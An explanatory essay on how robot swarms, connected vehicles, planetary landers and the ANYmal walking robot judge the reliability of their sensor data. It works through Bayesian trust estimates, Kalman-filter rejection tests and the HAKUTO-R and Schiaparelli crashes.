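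While the sensors were decaying, assuming the wrong decay rate made little difference to the estimates of $f$, but assuming the wrong starting accuracy made them clearly worse. This helps in practice, because measuring a sensor before a mission is usually easier than predicting how it will decay. With the right starting accuracy, BayesCPF did about as well as a version that received the true accuracy at every step. It also worked about as well on sensors that weren't decaying, provided the robots assumed no decay.

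The error caused by a wrong starting accuracy depended on how much of the floor was black. When the robots overrated their sensors, the errors were smallest near $f = 0.55$. A robot that believes its sensor is perfect, when it is right 80% of the time, will estimate 0.53 on a floor that is 55% black but 0.77 on one that is 95% black. When the robots underrated their sensors, the pattern reversed. The estimate on the 95% floor tends to reach the maximum of 1, where it is wrong by only 0.05, while the estimate on the 55% floor can be too high by as much as 0.45.

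### When the decay stops

In one set of simulations, accuracy fell to 0.5 and stayed there. The estimates of $f$ then became useless, because a sensor with that accuracy reports half the tiles as black on any floor. Even so, BayesCPF had lower errors than the version that knew the true accuracy. Chin and Pinciroli attribute this to a quirk of the formula, which divides by $2\hat b - 1$. When a robot correctly estimates its accuracy as very close to 0.5, it divides by almost zero, and its estimate of $f$ swings between 0 and 1. BayesCPF's noisier accuracy estimates kept some of its estimates of $f$ between those extremes, which happened to reduce the error.

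The set in which accuracy levelled off at 0.7 is more telling, since those sensors still carried information. Errors were much lower than with useless sensors, but the drift model was now wrong. The filter kept lowering the assumed accuracy at every prediction step, and the faster the decay it assumed, the larger the errors in $f$. The readings counter this decline when the floor is far from half black, but hardly do so when it is 55% black. On a 55% black floor, a sensor with an accuracy of 0.7 reports black 52% of the time. A robot that assumes an accuracy of 0.7 correctly estimates $f$ as 0.55, but one whose assumed accuracy has drifted to 0.6 estimates 0.60, and one whose assumed accuracy has drifted to 0.52 concludes that the entire floor is black. At the true rate of decay and with no correction from the readings, the assumed accuracy would take half an hour to fall from 0.7 to 0.52.

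Chin and Pinciroli saw something similar on six small wheeled robots, which they ran on a floor about three metres square that was 44.8% black. They ran four trials of 20,000 steps in each configuration and collected more than 22 hours of data in total. The robots' software flipped some readings to imitate a sensor whose accuracy decayed three times as fast as in the simulations and levelled off at 0.7. In every trial, the assumed accuracy ended at 0.5.

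Even so, while the sensors were decaying, some configurations estimated $f$ about as well as robots with perfect sensors. This is weaker support than it sounds, because on such a floor a robot that believed its sensor was perfect would estimate about 0.48 with a true accuracy of 0.7, an error of only 0.03. The errors were largest when the robots started with perfect sensors but assumed 0.8, which put them closer to 0.5 from the beginning. Errors were also higher overall than in simulation, which Chin and Pinciroli attribute to the faster decay, the smaller swarm, corrupted messages and a floor whose tiles were not quite evenly mixed.

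A practical fix might be to give the filter two drift models, one in which the decay continues and one in which it has stopped, with a probability for each. That would help on a floor that is 95% black, but near half black the readings wouldn't show which model is correct either.

### Trust based on consistency

BayesCPF is designed for gradual decay, not for a robot that suddenly starts sending false data. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) addresses that problem for cars and roadside sensors that share data at an intersection. An attacker may control some of these agents and add imaginary vehicles to their reports, delete real ones or shift their positions. A central computer merges the reports using weights that MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, assigns to each agent.

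MATE keeps a beta distribution for the trust in each agent and another for each object that the agents report. The corridor detector also used a beta distribution, based on counts of right and wrong readings. Here no one knows the right answers, so MATE checks whether the agents' reports are consistent. It uses each agent's laser scan to work out what that agent should see, so that a car doesn't lose trust for missing a pedestrian hidden by a bus. An agent that reports an object adds to the object's positive count, in proportion to the agent's own trust. An agent that should have seen the object but didn't report it adds to the negative count. The agents then gain or lose trust according to how believable their reported objects are. Since trust should be harder to gain than to lose, MATE can give negative evidence extra weight. Between updates, trust drifts back towards its starting value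 or becomes less certain.

Suppose four agents, each with a mean trust of 0.8, have a clear view of the same spot, and one reports a car that isn't there. If the car's trust starts at Beta(1, 1) and we leave out the extra weight on negative evidence, it ends at Beta(1.8, 3.4), a mean of 0.35. If two agents report the car, its mean trust is 0.50. If three do, it is 0.65, and trust in the one honest agent begins to fall because it doesn't report the car.

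Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in a driving simulator with four agents per scene. When one agent reported imaginary objects, MATE removed 94% of the error that the attack had added to the shared picture. The error score combines position errors with penalties for missing and extra objects. MATE's trust estimates scored 87% for agents and 92% for objects, where 100% means full trust in everything genuine and none in anything false. When two of the four agents reported imaginary objects that wandered at random, MATE cut the error by an average of 76%. In a third scene, an attacker deleted two objects from one agent's reports. The shared picture barely changed because other agents could see the objects, but MATE still identified the compromised agent.

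These are good results, with half the agents compromised in one case. They depend on the other agents having overlapping views and not making the same false reports. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers could reinforce one another's imaginary objects, and that a single agent's report can't be checked where no other agent is looking. MATE also treats all the trust values as independent, although each is computed from the others. An object that wrongly loses trust can therefore lower the trust placed in an agent that reported it correctly. An operator can reduce these risks by adding a few agents that deserve high trust from the start, but the reason for trusting them has to come from outside the system.

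### Weights without an accuracy estimate

In *DGF-Asym* (Husain and Kaiser, 2026), robots have to agree on the position of a goal without any estimate of accuracy. Each robot's estimate is a weighted average of its own observation and its peers' reports. Every 25 seconds, a robot raises the weight on its own observations if its peers' estimates have moved towards its own more than usual, and lowers it if they have moved less. This rule comes from the DeGroot-Friedkin model, a theory of how opinions spread in human groups.

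Husain and Kaiser add a separate weight for each peer, based on hindsight. A robot looks back ten seconds and asks whose estimate was closer to what it believes now, its own or the peer's. If $U$ is the peer's advantage in metres, the weight is

$$w = \frac{10}{1 + 9e^{-U}}$$

A peer that did as well as the robot gets a weight of 1. One that was two metres closer gets 4.5, and one that was two metres further away gets 0.15.

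In the main simulated test, one of the five robots at a time had a faulty camera that reported random positions in an arena 50 metres square. Husain and Kaiser compared DGF-Asym with the original DeGroot-Friedkin model, which weights all peers equally, and with AOL-C and AOL-1P, which learn their weights from a reward signal. Each of the 40 test periods counted as a success if the group's error stayed below a threshold for long enough.

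| Method | Median final error | Success, 1 second | Success, 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGF-Asym | 1.16 m | 85% | 82.5% |
| DeGroot-Friedkin | 4.39 m | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| AOL-C | 4.93 m | 100% | 0% |
| AOL-1P | 5.26 m | 100% | 0% |

The success rates are hard to compare because each method's threshold was based on its own error without faults. The final errors are easier to compare, and DGF-Asym's were much lower, except that the AOL methods had lower errors when a larger share of the robots was faulty, especially in groups of ten. DGF-Asym was also slower, taking a median of 349 seconds to reach the one-second criterion, against 102 for AOL-1P.

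Husain and Kaiser point out that the hindsight test works only if the group's estimates generally move towards the truth. If the group drifts towards a wrong position, the robots that were already close to that position gain weight. The weights also aren't probabilities. A weight of 4.5 doesn't measure how often a peer is right, so a planner could not use it to calculate a chance of mission success.

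### Sensors that fail together

All of these methods treat agreement between sensors as evidence, but its strength depends on whether the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, and each sensor is wrong 10% of the time. If two sensors with independent errors both report "yes", the probability that they are right is 98.8%. If they always fail together, it is 90%, the same as for one sensor.

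In the mixed case, unanimous readings can become less reliable as the number of sensors grows. Suppose that a shared fault makes every sensor wrong 5% of the time, and that independent errors bring each sensor's total to 10%. Two sensors that agree are right 94% of the time, but ten that agree are right 92% of the time and twenty only 87%, which is below the 90% for a single sensor. Independent errors would usually cause some disagreement among twenty sensors, so unanimity makes the shared fault more likely.

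Tests of these methods rarely include faults that affect a whole neighbourhood of robots at once, as a cloud over a reef would. In *Online Fault-Tolerant Dynamic Event Region Detection in Sensor Networks via Trust Model*, Wang and Liu (2017) scored each sensor by the share of its neighbours with similar readings. With 10% of 100 simulated sensors faulty, their method misjudged at most one location at each of three time steps. But they chose the faulty sensors at random, so each was likely to have mostly healthy neighbours, which is the easiest case for a neighbourhood vote. The faulty cameras in the DGF-Asym tests reported random positions, which would seldom agree with each other.

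An Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast near Perpignan in November 2008 had this kind of fault. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without covering the sensors properly, and water got into at least two of them. The water froze at cruising altitude, and those two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, confirms that they did not move again. The readings were plausible and nearly equal because both sensors had frozen while measuring the same steady flight.

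The crew then slowed down at low altitude to check the automatic stall protections, which could not activate because two sensors were stuck. The third sensor did set off a stall warning, but the pilots lost control and all seven people on board died. Other factors contributed, including the crew's lack of training for such checks. The agreement between the two stuck sensors was very weak evidence that their readings were correct, because the same rinse had disabled both.

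An independent check helps where more sensors of the same kind, washed in the same way, would not have helped much. The swarm could use a patch of floor whose colours the robots already know. With 100 readings there, a robot would estimate a sensor accuracy of 0.8 to within about 0.08, however many of its neighbours' sensors had also decayed.

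## How the Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R landers misjudged their own altitude data

A planetary lander gets one descent, with no nearby vehicles to compare readings with and no chance to stop and test its sensors over known ground. It usually has two sources of altitude data. One is an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses rotation and acceleration so that the software can calculate how far the lander has moved and turned since its last known position. The other is a radar or laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the ground. When the two disagree, the software has to choose between them or combine them.

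Two landers crashed because their software mishandled a disagreement between correct distance measurements and its own wrong estimates. HAKUTO-R Mission 1, which tried to land on the Moon in April 2023, ignored a working rangefinder. Schiaparelli, which tried to land on Mars in October 2016, accepted readings from a working radar but combined them with a badly wrong estimate of its orientation.

### The rejection test

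Errors in inertial navigation build up over time, so a lander needs rangefinder readings to correct them. The usual tool is the extended Kalman filter, which the robot swarm also used. Many navigation filters first apply a rejection test, a rule that discards a reading when it lies too far from what the system expected. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, give the standard version. The filter predicts the next reading from its current estimate and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. It then compares the difference with the spread it would expect if everything were working. For a single altitude reading, the test statistic is

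$$d^2 = \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{P+R}$$

where $y$ is the reading, $\hat y$ is the prediction, $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the sensor's noise. The filter discards the reading if $d^2$ exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations, and would discard about one good reading in 370 if the variances were right and the errors followed a bell curve.

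Suppose a lander predicts an altitude of 2,000 metres with a standard deviation of 60 metres, and its rangefinder has a standard deviation of 80 metres. The expected spread of the difference is √(60² + 80²), or 100 metres. A reading of 2,150 metres differs from the prediction by 1.5 times that spread, so $d^2$ = 2.25 and the filter accepts it. The filter gives the reading a weight of $P/(P+R)$ = 0.36, which moves the estimate to 2,054 metres and cuts its standard deviation to 48 metres. A reading of 2,500 metres differs by 5 times the spread, so $d^2$ = 25 and the filter discards it, leaving the estimate at 2,000 metres.

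The test is useful because a single wild reading can throw off a Kalman filter for a long time. Carpenter and D'Souza add that large corrections break the extended Kalman filter's linear approximation even when the sensor is healthy. They also report that NASA has flown such filters on well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions, and on many others, without attributing a failure to one.

But $d^2$ stays the same if you swap the reading and the prediction. A large value shows that something in the calculation is wrong. The error could be in the reading, the prediction or one of the variances, but the rule always attributes it to the reading.

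The variance $P$ is a particular weakness because it is the filter's own estimate of how wrong it might be. Suppose the true standard deviation of the altitude estimate in the example is 300 metres, not 60. About a third of good readings will then differ from the prediction by more than 300 metres, and the filter will discard them, even though they would have corrected the estimate most.

Rejecting a good reading also keeps later readings from correcting the error. If the lander is really at 2,500 metres, the filter carries its 500-metre error into the next prediction. The next good reading differs from that prediction by about the same amount, so the filter discards it too. The estimate can recover only if $P$ grows enough between accepted readings that the filter stops rejecting the sensor's data. For an error of 3 kilometres and a threshold of three standard deviations, the expected spread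 would have to reach 1,000 metres. That takes about 17 minutes if the spread grows mainly because the lander's vertical speed is uncertain by 1 metre per second.

If a filter has started discarding readings because its variance is too small, Carpenter and D'Souza recommend that operators reset the variance and keep the estimate, provided the estimate is still sound. They also recommend a switch with three settings for each type of measurement. "Accept" applies the test, while "inhibit" discards the measurement and "force" uses it, regardless of the test result. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020), a short bulletin, adds that a spacecraft should keep a backup estimate of its trajectory that no measurement has altered. The backup helps when bad readings have corrupted the main estimate, but not when a lander has gone wrong by ignoring good readings. Operators on Earth would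 also struggle to use the switches during a Mars landing, because radio signals take minutes to travel between the planets.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Tokyo company ispace built HAKUTO-R Mission 1 as its first lunar lander. According to ispace (2023), the descent began at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April from about 100 kilometres up, with landing due at about 01:43. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the lander's inertial altitude estimate had initially converged with the laser rangefinder's measurements.

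HAKUTO-R's planned landing site was inside Atlas crater. As the lander crossed the rim, the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the rangefinder correctly measured an equal rise in altitude. This reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the permitted limit, so the software classed it as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's altitude data from then on.

The lander then carried out the rest of its landing sequence almost perfectly, but 5 kilometres too high. When its estimated altitude was zero, it was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second. It kept descending at about that speed, but would have needed well over an hour to cover the remaining 5 kilometres. When the fuel ran out, it fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

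The jump at the rim explains about 3 of the 5 kilometres. The company's announcement doesn't explain the rest, but drift in the uncorrected inertial estimate and a further drop in the ground beyond the rim may have contributed.

Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, said that blocking the rangefinder was a deliberate choice to make the lander "more robust against a sensor hardware failure." This was a reasonable aim, because a broken rangefinder that suddenly gave a reading of 20 metres could have made the lander shut down its engines far above the ground. But the rule depended on the software's expectations about the terrain, which were suited to a different place.

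ispace originally planned to land at Lacus Somniorum, a lava plain with few craters. It changed the site after the critical design review of February 2021, the stage at which engineers normally settle a design. Moon Monday, a newsletter by the space writer Jatan Mehta, reported that the company chose the final site only a month before the launch in December 2022. Ujiie said the move was meant to maximize the mission's benefit to the company and its customers. The company had run many landing simulations with real terrain data, but its most extensive tests were for the old site. It concluded that the simulations had not adequately covered the terrain along the new route.

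A sudden rise of 3 kilometres in the altitude reading almost certainly means a broken sensor over a flat plain, but a working sensor was bound to measure one on the way into Atlas crater. The software's rule stayed the same when the landing site changed. As can happen with the corridor detector, the test conditions didn't match the mission's. The American laboratory Draper supplied the software, but ispace accepted the blame because the failure was linked to requirements it had set.

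### Two explanations for one jump

A Bayesian version of the test would compare at least two explanations of the jump: that the sensor has failed, and that the estimate is wrong. Statisticians call a reading that is wrong only because of the sensor an additive outlier, and a sudden change in the true state an innovative outlier. The jump was an innovative outlier, because the lander's height above the ground really had changed by 3 kilometres, even though the lander had not climbed that far.

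Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, point out that a sensor glitch and a real change have a similar effect on the next reading. Later readings differ because they return to their earlier level after a glitch but stay at the new level after a real change.

A filter built to handle either real jumps in the state or spikes in the sensor data tends to handle the other badly. In simulations, *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012) found that a filter designed for jumps followed a real jump almost at once, while an ordinary Kalman filter lagged behind. A filter designed for spikes ignored spikes that disturbed the ordinary filter. But Fisch and colleagues note that when the state does jump, a filter designed for spikes adjusts its estimate even less than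 an ordinary one. HAKUTO-R's rejection rule was an extreme case, because it didn't adjust the altitude estimate to the rejected readings at all.

Fisch and colleagues' filter keeps several estimates, each assuming that different readings or state changes were abnormal, and weights them by how well they fit the data. After a jump in the readings, its probability distribution can have two peaks. For HAKUTO-R, one would have been near the old altitude estimate and the other about 3 kilometres higher. Later readings would then have shifted probability towards one of the peaks.

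An illustrative calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that just after the jump, the software assigns ten-to-one odds that the rangefinder is broken rather than the estimate wrong. It then checks whether each new reading falls at the lander's rate of descent. A working rangefinder passes this check 95% of the time, and a broken one that gives erratic readings passes 20% of the time. Each passing reading multiplies the odds of a broken sensor by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. After three such readings, the probability that the estimate is wrong has risen from 9% to 91%. After five, it is above 99%. The lander's software had already stopped using the rangefinder's readings, although many minutes of descent remained in which to collect more.

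The calculation does not account for a rangefinder that develops a constant error of 3 kilometres but otherwise works normally. Its readings would pass every check, like those of the fuel gauge that always reads one mark too high. A terrain map could expose the error. If the map shows a 3-kilometre drop at the lander's estimated position, a working rangefinder should report a 3-kilometre rise in altitude there, and a faulty one would be very unlikely to report the same rise at the same place.

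The lander could also have used touchdown as an independent check on its altitude estimate. A lander at zero altitude and descending at 1 metre per second should touch the ground almost immediately, so a minute or two without contact made the estimate of zero very implausible. Accepting the rangefinder's readings again would then have revealed the true altitude, though perhaps with too little fuel left to land.

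Keeping both explanations open delays the filter's response. *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work* (Ruckdeschel, 2010) describes following real changes and damping false ones as somewhat conflicting goals. Ruckdeschel's hybrid filter handles both kinds of outlier, but with a delay, because it needs further readings to tell them apart. A lander has to keep steering in the meantime, and it can't steer by the average of the two estimates. If it might be at 2 kilometres or at 5, neither explanation supports an altitude of 3.5 kilometres. Fisch and colleagues tried their filter on machine temperatures and server data, where a delay of a few readings does little harm. On a lander, their filter would need a rule for what to do while both explanations are still possible.

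### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. The main account of its failure is *EXOMARS 2016*, an inquiry report by the agency's inspector general (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

Schiaparelli entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016 and slowed as planned. Its parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). As the parachute inflated, the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. One swing was faster than the inertial measurement unit (IMU) could measure, so the unit set a flag to show that it had reached its limit, or saturated.

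The flag stayed up for about a second. During that time the software added up the lander's rotation as if it were turning steadily in one direction at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging to and fro. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated attitude, meaning the lander's orientation in space, was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the lander was almost upside down in the software's calculations.

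The project team had believed that the flag would last only 15 milliseconds. At the same rate of rotation, that would have produced an error of two or three degrees, and Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would then probably have succeeded. After the supplier delivered the unit, nobody had tested how it behaved at its limit.

The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally, tilting by less than 3 degrees. It dropped its front heat shield and switched on its radar, which worked properly. Radar measures distance along its beam, so the software has to convert that distance to a height:

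$$h = \rho \cos\theta$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance and $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and the vertical. For a beam pointing straight down, $\theta$ is 0 and the height equals the distance. With an error of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a correct distance of 4 kilometres becomes a height of −3.9 kilometres, which is below the surface of Mars.

The software compared the radar's results with its inertial estimates before using them, and this consistency check failed for more than five seconds. A time limit then expired, and the software began using the radar data anyway, on the assumption that landing was impossible without it. It also kept using the attitude estimate, and nothing on board checked whether the resulting altitude was plausible.

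The calculated altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it at 14:46:49, 76 seconds before the expected landing time. The braking thrusters came on two seconds later. They were programmed to stop when the lander's energy, calculated from its speed and altitude, fell below a set level. The calculated altitude of about −3.6 kilometres subtracted as much energy as a speed of 160 metres per second would add, so the condition was met immediately. The thrusters stopped after the minimum of 3 seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned duration as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres, switched on its surface instruments on the way down, and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

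The consistency check correctly detected an inconsistency, but the designers had mistakenly considered only radar failures as possible causes in their fault analysis. In Bayesian terms, they had given a wrong attitude estimate a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, whatever the evidence.

The negative altitude was strong evidence of an attitude error. A distance can't be negative, and when the lander is the right way up, the cosine of its tilt is positive, so even a wrong radar distance gives a positive altitude. A faulty radar could produce a negative altitude only if the number itself were corrupted in some odd way, while a large attitude error produces one easily.

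Suppose the designers had given a radar fault a prior probability of 1% and a gross attitude error 0.1%, and had expected a radar fault to lead to a negative altitude one time in a thousand and a gross attitude error to do so half the time. After a negative altitude, the weights are 0.01 × 0.001 for the radar fault and 0.001 × 0.5 for the attitude error. The attitude error is therefore 50 times as likely, a probability of 98%. The inputs are guesses, but the attitude error would still be more likely after large changes to them.

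The saturation flag had also shown, less than a minute before the radar came on, that the attitude estimate might be wrong. The radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which Tolker-Nielsen notes it could not have done if the lander had been upside down. His report recommends simple plausibility checks on altitude. For example, it can't be negative, can't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in a second, and should roughly match the timetable worked out before the flight.

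Schiaparelli's simulations, like HAKUTO-R's, left out an important effect. The parachute model ignored how a canopy's area pulses at supersonic speed, so the predicted swings were too gentle. In a significant number of the simulations that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran after the crash, the swings exceeded the IMU's limit. Engineers usually estimate a lander's chance of success from thousands of simulated descents, so the estimate doesn't account for hazards the simulator omits.

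### Relying on a sensor because the mission needs it

The rule that forced the radar into use is not foolish in itself. Let $p$ be the probability that a sensor is working, $a$ the chance of success if the lander uses it and it works, $b$ the chance if the lander uses it and it doesn't work, and $c$ the chance if the lander ignores it. Using the sensor is the better choice when

$$pa + (1-p)b > c$$

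If the lander will certainly crash without the sensor, $c$ is zero. Acting on the sensor's readings is then worthwhile for any $p$ above zero, even 1%, as long as a working sensor gives some chance of landing.

The argument holds only if ignoring the sensor leaves almost no chance of success. A crewed lander that can abort to orbit is different, because $c$ then includes the chance of getting the crew home. The argument also treats all failures as equally bad, which is fair for an unoccupied lander over an empty plain but not for a drone over a town.

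Schiaparelli's designers had compared using the radar with ignoring it, but overlooked a third option that was better than either. The lander needed the radar, but its software could have kept the measured distances and discarded the attitude estimate. The lander was hanging almost straight down from its parachute, so assuming that it was vertical would probably have given an altitude within a few per cent of the truth. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the inquiry board thought the radar could have been used to work out the attitude relative to the vertical, and that a landing might still have been possible.

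Needing a reading also doesn't make it more likely to be correct. When the time limit expired, Schiaparelli began using its calculated altitude, but that altitude was no more likely to be right than before. A person who uses the "force" setting in NASA's scheme may have information that the filter lacks, such as why the test is failing. The expiry of Schiaparelli's timer showed only that the check had kept failing, which if anything was evidence against the altitude.

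An estimate of mission success must account for the chance that the altitude is wrong. Suppose that after the failed check, the altitude had a 30% chance of being right, and the lander would succeed 90% of the time with a correct altitude and never with a wrong one. The chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. A planner may choose the right action by assuming the sensor works, since the landing would fail anyway if it didn't. But if the planner also reports 90% as its chance of success, it overstates that chance, because the 90% applies only when the altitude is correct.

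Once the radar was in use, Schiaparelli's software treated the altitude like any other estimate, and three seconds later it took the irreversible step of releasing the parachute. A system that still assigned the altitude only a 30% chance of being right would have had reason to look for more evidence first. With 76 seconds to go and about 30 seconds of thruster firing planned, it would have had perhaps 40 seconds in which to do so. Waiting indefinitely would also have ended in a crash, so the right delay depends on how fast the evidence improves and how fast the lander is descending.

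The same reasoning counts against HAKUTO-R's permanent block on its rangefinder. If the lander was unlikely to complete its descent on inertial navigation alone, it could have kept checking the rangefinder's readings without necessarily acting on them, and it had little to lose by doing so, even with a suspected fault.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 2

The company's second lander, RESILIENCE, crashed on the Moon in June 2025, also because it lacked a good altitude reading. ispace (2025) traced this crash to the laser rangefinder's hardware, not the guidance software. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reported that the company said the software fixes made after the first crash had worked.

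Resilience's rangefinder gave no valid altitude until the lander was less than 900 metres up, according to Seradata's *Hakuto-R M2 'Resilience' crashes on Moon after laser rangefinder fault* (2025). By then the lander was descending at 66 metres per second instead of the planned 44. At the same rate of braking, stopping from the higher speed takes 2.25 times the distance. Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing* reported that contact ended at 193 metres, with the lander still moving at 42 metres per second.

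The instrument was a new model, because the supplier had stopped making the rangefinder used on the first mission. ispace thinks the new one either deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as expected. In a later issue of Moon Monday, Mehta suggested that ispace had probably not checked the rangefinder in space before the descent, but called this speculation. Such a check might have lowered the estimated chance of success while there was still time to change the plan.

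No rule for weighing readings could have helped much here, because there were no readings for most of the descent. The lander needed another source of altitude data, and according to Payload it had no visual sensor that could provide it. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) summarizes an outside review that made seven recommendations. These include better fault detection and the use of terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander works out its position by matching images of the ground to a stored map. That would provide an independent check on the rangefinder, and the map would also show where the crater rims are.

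## A walking robot that learns when to ignore its view of the terrain

Engineers wrote the rules by which the two landers accepted or rejected altitude data. A neural network can instead learn how much weight to give each input by training on simulated sensor failures. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version of this approach in a controller for a four-legged robot called ANYmal, and later walking robots have built on it.

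ANYmal uses laser scanners or depth cameras (exteroception) to build a map of terrain heights, which it updates 20 times a second. The controller reads 208 heights from the map, 52 around each foot. The robot also has internal sensors (proprioception) that measure its joints and the motion of its body, and a network can infer from these measurements whether a foot has touched the ground. The map shows a step before the robot reaches it, while the joint sensors register the step only when a leg hits it.

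The map often fails outdoors. Snow was so reflective and had so little texture that the cameras could not measure depth, which left the map empty. A reflective metal floor showed up as a trench, overhanging branches as tall obstacles, and soft vegetation as solid ground. The joint sensors keep working in all these conditions, so a footstep is a fairly independent check on the map. But the robot also uses its leg movements to position each new scan, so the map shifts when its feet slip.

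### Training on corrupted maps

Miki and colleagues trained two networks in simulation. They trained the first, the "teacher", by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for walking at the commanded speed and penalizing slips and collisions. The teacher received the exact terrain heights, along with information that ANYmal can't measure directly, such as the friction under each foot. They then trained the second, the "student", to reproduce the teacher's joint commands from only the information available to the real robot. The real robot runs the student with no further training.

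The researchers added errors to the student's terrain heights. The errors were small and ordinary 60% of the time. In another 30% of cases, the researchers shifted the heights around each foot by a large amount, as happens when the position estimate drifts or the ground gives way. In the remaining 10%, they added so much noise that the map was useless. They also raised or lowered whole patches of terrain to imitate walking into vegetation or deep snow.

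The student's input did not identify which kind of map it was getting, but its footsteps provided evidence. Suppose a foot lands 12 centimetres below the mapped height, and that a gap this large occurs on 1% of steps with an ordinary map, 30% with a shifted map and 70% with a useless one. With these invented rates and the real 60/30/10 split as the prior, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of an ordinary map from 60% to about 4%. A shifted map is now the most likely, at 54%, and would still be useful because it shows the shape of a staircase even if the heights are wrong.

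An explicit Bayesian estimator would store those three probabilities. The student has no variables for them, but it matches the teacher better if it adjusts its commands as though it had used the probabilities to choose them.

### The belief state and the gate

One footstep is weak evidence, so the student needs a memory. It uses a recurrent network, which carries some of its internal activity forward from one time step to the next. The recurrent network and the gate together produce a belief state of 120 numbers:

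$$b'_t,\; h_{t+1} = \text{RNN}(o^p_t,\; l^e_t,\; h_t)$$

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\bigl(g_a(b'_t)\bigr)$$

$$b_t = g_b(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot l^e_t$$

Here $o^p_t$ is the proprioceptive input and $h_t$ is the memory. Another network compresses the mapped heights into 96 numbers, the terrain features $l^e_t$. The recurrent network combines all three into a provisional belief $b'_t$ and an updated memory. Two small networks, $g_a$ and $g_b$, then process the provisional belief. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each output of $g_a$ into the range from 0 to 1, and the results form the gate $\alpha_t$, which has one value per terrain feature. The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature is multiplied by its own gate value.

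Suppose a terrain feature has the value 2. If $g_a$ outputs 3 for it, the gate value is 0.95 and the feature adds 1.9 to the final belief. If $g_a$ outputs −4, the gate value is 0.02 and the feature adds only 0.04.

The terrain features can still influence the student's belief when the gate is closed, because they also enter the recurrent network and can reach the belief through $g_b(b'_t)$. The gate controls only a shortcut that carries the current features directly into the belief.

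Training adjusts the student's weights, including those of the gate, to reduce the sum of two errors:

$$L = \lVert a_t - a_t^{\text{teacher}} \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert \hat x_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the student's commands and the teacher's. The second is the reconstruction loss, which compares the true terrain heights and other hidden facts, $x_t$, with $\hat x_t$, a decoder network's estimate of them from the belief state. Copying a corrupted map into the belief would increase this loss, because the target is the uncorrupted terrain. The best possible estimate under this loss is the average of the possible terrains, weighted by their posterior probabilities under the training conditions, though trained networks may not come close to this exact Bayesian answer.

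Neither term includes sensor reliability. Nobody programmed the controller to compute it, and the controller outputs only leg commands.

### Field trials and misleading terrain

ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre hiking loop on the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, in 78 minutes. A hiking planner suggests 76 minutes for people. The route climbed 120 metres, with slopes of up to 38%. The robot never fell, and stopped only for new batteries and a detached shoe. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves, four ANYmals with this controller covered more than 1,700 metres without a fall.

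To measure what the map contributed, Miki and colleagues compared the controller with an earlier "blind" one that used only proprioception. The blind controller began to fail at steps 20 centimetres high, while the new one reliably climbed steps of 30.5 centimetres. On flat ground the new one walked at 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as the blind one. The robot held back from steps higher than 32 centimetres, which Miki and colleagues attribute to training, where attempting such steps had usually lowered its reward. A robot that estimated a low chance of success would also hold back, but this controller doesn't output a probability that a route planner could use.

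The researchers also set up obstacles that the map would get wrong, and used the decoder to display the terrain in the student's belief state. A foam block looked solid, so the robot prepared to step onto it. When the foot sank, the decoded height dropped, and it stayed low after the foot had left the foam. The sensors missed a block of clear acrylic, but the decoded height rose once a leg hit it. When the researchers covered the sensors completely, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed, then landed hard on its front feet on the way down. In these demonstrations, the belief state changed in the right direction, though Miki and colleagues don't give success rates for them.

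A more systematic test compared the gated student with one trained without the gate on ten kinds of simulated terrain. With small map errors, the gated student's commands were closer to the teacher's on all ten, by an average of about 11%. With large errors, the average advantage was only about 5%, and the ungated student was marginally better on one terrain. The gate therefore seems to help mainly by letting accurate detail through. The ungated student could also discount a bad map, presumably because its recurrent network had learned to do so. Memory mattered more than the gate, since students without a recurrent network failed to reconstruct the hidden facts.

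### Attention to each foot

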